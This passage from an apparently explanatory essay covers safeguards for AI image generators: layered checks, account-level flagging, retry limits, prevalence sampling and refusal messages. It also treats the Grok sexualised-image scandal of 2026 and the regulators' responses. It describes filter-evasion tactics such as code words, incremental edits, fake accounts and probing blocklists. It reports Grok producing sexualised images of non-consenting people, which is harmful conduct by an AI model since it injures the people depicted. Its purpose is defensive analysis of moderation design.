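A rule that describes a harm lasts longer than a list of banned words. A ban on pictures of Pikachu, for example, still applies when fans change their code word. But people have to interpret the rule, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a yellow mouse in a chef's hat is too close to Pikachu. Such rules also work well for generators, because language models can now apply a written policy directly.

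Teams also combine fast checks with slower ones. Facebook updated simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complicated records about links and IP addresses took 5 to 10 seconds to update. Some totals, such as the number of different people who had posted a link, took up to a day.

An image or video generator can use a similar arrangement, and it has more time for the slower checks because its output takes a while to make. Checks for patterns across accounts can wait until the end of the day. The drawbacks are that a violation may reach the user before the slowest check finds it, and that the team has to maintain several systems instead of one.

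### Judging accounts as well as prompts

A single flag is weak evidence of evasion, but several on one account can be strong evidence. Suppose one user in 1,000 is trying to evade the rules, and a check flags half of that user's prompts and 1% of everyone else's. The middle column below gives the probability that an account with a given number of flags in ten prompts belongs to an evader. The last column gives the same probability if one innocent user in 100 writes crime stories and the check flags 30% of those users' prompts.

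| Flags in ten prompts | All innocent users alike | Some write crime stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 51% | 4% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

With four flags, the company would almost certainly be right in the first case and nearly always wrong in the second. Real mistakes cluster like this because checks flag some subjects and groups far more than others, so a run of flags is a better reason to review an account than to suspend it automatically.

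Account histories also reveal evasion that individual prompts don't. A user can define a code word in one conversation and use it in another, or turn a harmless picture into a forbidden one through small edits. To detect this, the provider has to store prompts and link them to a person, which reduces users' privacy.

The right response depends on who controls the account. Facebook returned hijacked accounts to their owners and deleted fake ones. It tried to educate real people who annoyed others, such as those who sent friend requests to strangers. Stein and colleagues report that this education substantially improved users' behaviour. Some users of AI generators would probably also follow the rules if they understood them.

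### Slowing down retries

A user who makes many attempts has a good chance of getting past a filter, so services limit how quickly users can try again. Suppose the wait is one minute after the first refusal and doubles after each later one. The total wait after n refusals is then 2ⁿ − 1 minutes. A user who succeeds on the second attempt waits one minute, but one who needs 11 attempts waits about 17 hours, and one who needs 20 waits about a year.

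That calculation assumes one account per person. On Facebook, attackers created many fake accounts to get around per-account limits, and 20 accounts can make 20 attempts at once. Limits work better when an account requires something scarce, such as a payment card, but this also excludes people who can't or don't want to pay. Delays also annoy artists whose innocent prompts keep failing, so it makes sense to start with short ones.

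### Estimating what gets through

A company can estimate how prevalent violations are in the content its filters passed by having people label a random sample of it. The number of blocked prompts doesn't measure what the filters miss, because if blocks fall by half, users may be behaving better or may have found a workaround.

This takes a surprising amount of work when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is p and the company accepts a relative error of r, the sample needs about

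n = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

items, where 1.96 is the usual value for 95% confidence.

| True prevalence | Items for an error of ±50% | Items for an error of ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,500 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 15,000 | about 384,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 154,000 | about 3.8 million |

At 30 seconds an item, 384,000 items would take one person about 400 working days.

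The company can save time by sampling suspicious items more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the passed content as suspicious, and reviewers find violations in 8% of the flagged items and 0.02% of the rest. The prevalence of violations is then 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. Reviewing 5,000 flagged items and 50,000 others gives about the same precision as a simple random sample of 185,000. The company should still sample the unflagged items, because they will include any new evasion that the classifier misses.

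Labelling errors can distort a prevalence estimate even more than a small sample does. If reviewers label 0.5% of innocent items as violations, a true prevalence of 0.1% will look like 0.6%.

Sampling works as well for generators as for social networks, and a provider can also sample what it blocked. Facebook went further and exempted a small random group of users, called a holdout, from a rule. If a classifier labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, for instance, Facebook could check whether people in the holdout rejected them. A generator's provider could do this with a rule about cartoon characters, but it could hardly exempt users from a rule about sexual images of real people.

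### Keeping the checks up to date

Users often share workarounds on forums the provider doesn't run, so someone on the team has to read those forums. One public post can reveal a gap that would take months to appear in a random sample. That team member also has to judge whether a tip works, and shouldn't respond by banning every ordinary word a post mentions.

OpenAI also maintained internal image and audio search that could trace a video back to Sora. A moderator who found a bad video on another site could in principle use it to find out how the video had passed the checks.

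Teams also test a product before release, using both prompts it should block and prompts it should allow. OpenAI made its policies for Sora stricter than those for its image generators because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. Testing delays the release, and testers can't think of everything. If they make n attempts to evade the safeguards and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate for attempts like theirs is below about 3/n. Even after 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%.

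A set of innocent test prompts is just as useful later, when someone wants to change a rule. If the set includes a few requests for dessert, the team will find out before any user does that a ban on "custard" blocks harmless requests.

Teams also need to review old blocklist entries. Stein and colleagues note that training data becomes less relevant as attackers change their methods, and the same is true of blocklists. A team can record why it added each word and occasionally switch the entry from blocking to flagging. If reviewers find that hardly any of the flagged prompts break a rule, the team can stop blocking the word but keep counting it, in case evaders return to it. Few people want to be responsible for unblocking a word that turns out to matter, but the same advice applies to generators.

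### Whether to explain refusals

Teams disagree about how much to tell a user whose request they refuse. Facebook didn't tell suspected phishers that it had blocked their messages. The phishers could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims couldn't, so the phishers took longer to notice the block and look for a way around it.

This trick doesn't work for a generator, because the person who makes the request also receives the result. The nearest equivalent is to return a different, harmless picture without comment. An evader will probably notice, and an innocent user may think the generator is bad at drawing.

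Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied users' complaints about refusals. According to the university, they recommend meaningful feedback, warnings instead of outright blocks where possible, and more transparency, including about the lists of banned terms. Publishing a complete list seems to go too far for serious harms, since it also shows evaders which words are missing. But keeping a simple list secret doesn't protect it very well either, because patient users can find the blocked word by trial and error.

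Whether to explain a refusal depends on whom the explanation helps more. Suppose a check correctly blocks 990 requests out of a million and wrongly blocks 9,990. If naming the rule helps an extra 40% of the innocent users fix their prompts and an extra 5% of the rule-breakers evade the check, about 4,000 more legitimate requests and 50 more violations get through. The explanation is worth giving unless a violation does more than about 80 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

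By that standard, a company should probably explain why it refuses requests for cartoon characters but not why it refuses requests for sexual images of real people. The percentages are invented, but a company could measure the real ones for minor rules by explaining refusals to a random half of its users.

Separating explanations from appeals also resolves much of the disagreement. A user can ask for a second opinion without knowing which word or score caused the block. This gives innocent users a remedy, and evaders learn only whether the appeal succeeded. But the company has to pay someone to read the prompt and look at the picture.

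### People who read the prompts

Human reviewers can recognise jokes, context and new codes that automated checks miss. They also label the samples and decide the appeals. But no company can afford to have them check everything. OpenAI said its human review for Sora focused on the highest-impact harms.

At the service with 10 million prompts a day, the classifier flags 109,400 of them. If a reviewer handles 960 items in an eight-hour day, the company needs 114 reviewers for the flags alone, and each sees about 83 violations a day. If the company sends reviewers only the prompts that two independent checks both flag, it needs only 11, but each sees more than 800 violations a day. Better automated checks reduce the number of people who see terrible material but make the job worse for those who remain.

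*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes such work, though the people doing it are contractors who rate the output of Microsoft's Copilot, not moderators. The article, which 404 Media published in September, draws on internal documents about the contractors. At least hundreds of people sometimes see users' prompts and uploaded photos. One worker told 404 Media that faces are always visible and that many of the prompts are sexual and "dubiously consensual".

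The contractors judge which edited picture looks better, even when the edit sexualises somebody. Some also came across content promoting anorexia. "I recoiled," one wrote on an internal message board. These workers bear much of the strain of human review, although they were not hired to block harmful content.

Having people review uploaded photos raises a privacy problem, whether or not the reviewers are moderators. Users probably expect that nobody else will see their uploads. The people pictured may not know about the upload, and a review meant to protect them also shows their picture to another stranger. Blurring faces would help in some cases, but a reviewer may need to see the face to judge whether the person is real or is a child.

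Cox's report relies on leaked documents and an anonymous worker, so it can't show what share of Copilot prompts human reviewers read. But Copilot doesn't seem to be an isolated case. Earlier that month, 404 Media reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, some of whom review real ChatGPT prompts.

### Grok's image edits in January 2026

The social network X learned many of these lessons too late. In late 2025, it added an image editor based on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A stranger could take a photo from somebody else's post, turn it into a sexualised image, and circulate it on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

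Users soon did this on a huge scale. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two every second. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

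According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". This figure doesn't measure how common violations are on X, because the sample covered only posts that mentioned Grok and a picture of someone in swimwear may be legitimate.

X first responded to Grok-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by blaming its users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that on 3 January the company threatened suspension and legal consequences for people who prompted Grok for illegal material, but announced no changes to Grok. Suspending accounts can deter some people, but it happens after Grok has generated the image.

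On 9 January, X limited the image tools on its network to paying subscribers. These users have card details on file, which in theory makes them easier to identify (Fortune, 2026). But anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", The Week reported in *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

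X restricted the edits themselves on 14 January. DW quotes its announcement that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such pictures where they are illegal. TechSpot mentions reports that the restriction on edits was easy to bypass.

Nine journalists then tested Grok with photos of themselves and each other, as described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the same investigation, gives the results:

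| Dates of the test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The restrictions had some effect on Grok's public account on X, which was no longer producing as many images. But the Grok chatbot often complied with the journalists' requests, even after they warned it that the people in the photos had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

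The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance with so few requests. The journalists also chose the requests themselves, so neither figure applies to everyday use. But the comparison with the other chatbots does show that existing safeguards could stop these requests, which were hardly disguised. Grok's refusals were also uninformative, since only seven of the 24 requests that produced no sexualised image led to a message calling the request inappropriate.

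X had apparently done little to prepare. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and that one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### What the regulators did

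Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January and continued it after the new restrictions. Ofcom was investigating, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

California's attorney general was also investigating by mid-January, as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports. The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

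British law had a gap that applies to AI generators in general. On 3 February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or find through search, and it requires age checks for pornography, but it mostly doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user. From 6 February, a separate law made it a crime for users to create or request intimate images of people without their consent.

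In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform. In October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had by then fixed a flaw in its age checks, leaving Ofcom to judge how X handled illegal content and complaints.

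Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November, accusing it of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Chen (2026) explains in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that the cases rest on consumer protection law. Oregon's attorney general said that the company treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. X replied that users had deliberately got around its protections. Some surely did, but the journalists did not need to in their January tests. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

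### Models that people run themselves

All of these measures require a provider that receives the prompt. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run it themselves. Its developer can build in safeguards before publishing it, but users can then alter their copies. The developer doesn't see their prompts, can't slow their retries or suspend their accounts, and can't fix copies that people already have.

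Companies can still restrict hosting and distribution. A site that offers models for download can remove one made for abuse, and an app store can refuse an app. In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app from their stores, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. App stores have less influence over websites, which people can visit without installing anything.

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that, from 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act prohibits AI-generated sexual content made without consent. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can't put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

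Nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites were still online on the afternoon the EU's ban took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a large fine will deter only operators whom the authorities can find and force to pay.

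Once somebody posts a picture, a social network can remove it and use its hash to block further copies, even if the model that produced it runs on a home computer. In September, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. No service can check a picture that its maker keeps on their own computer.
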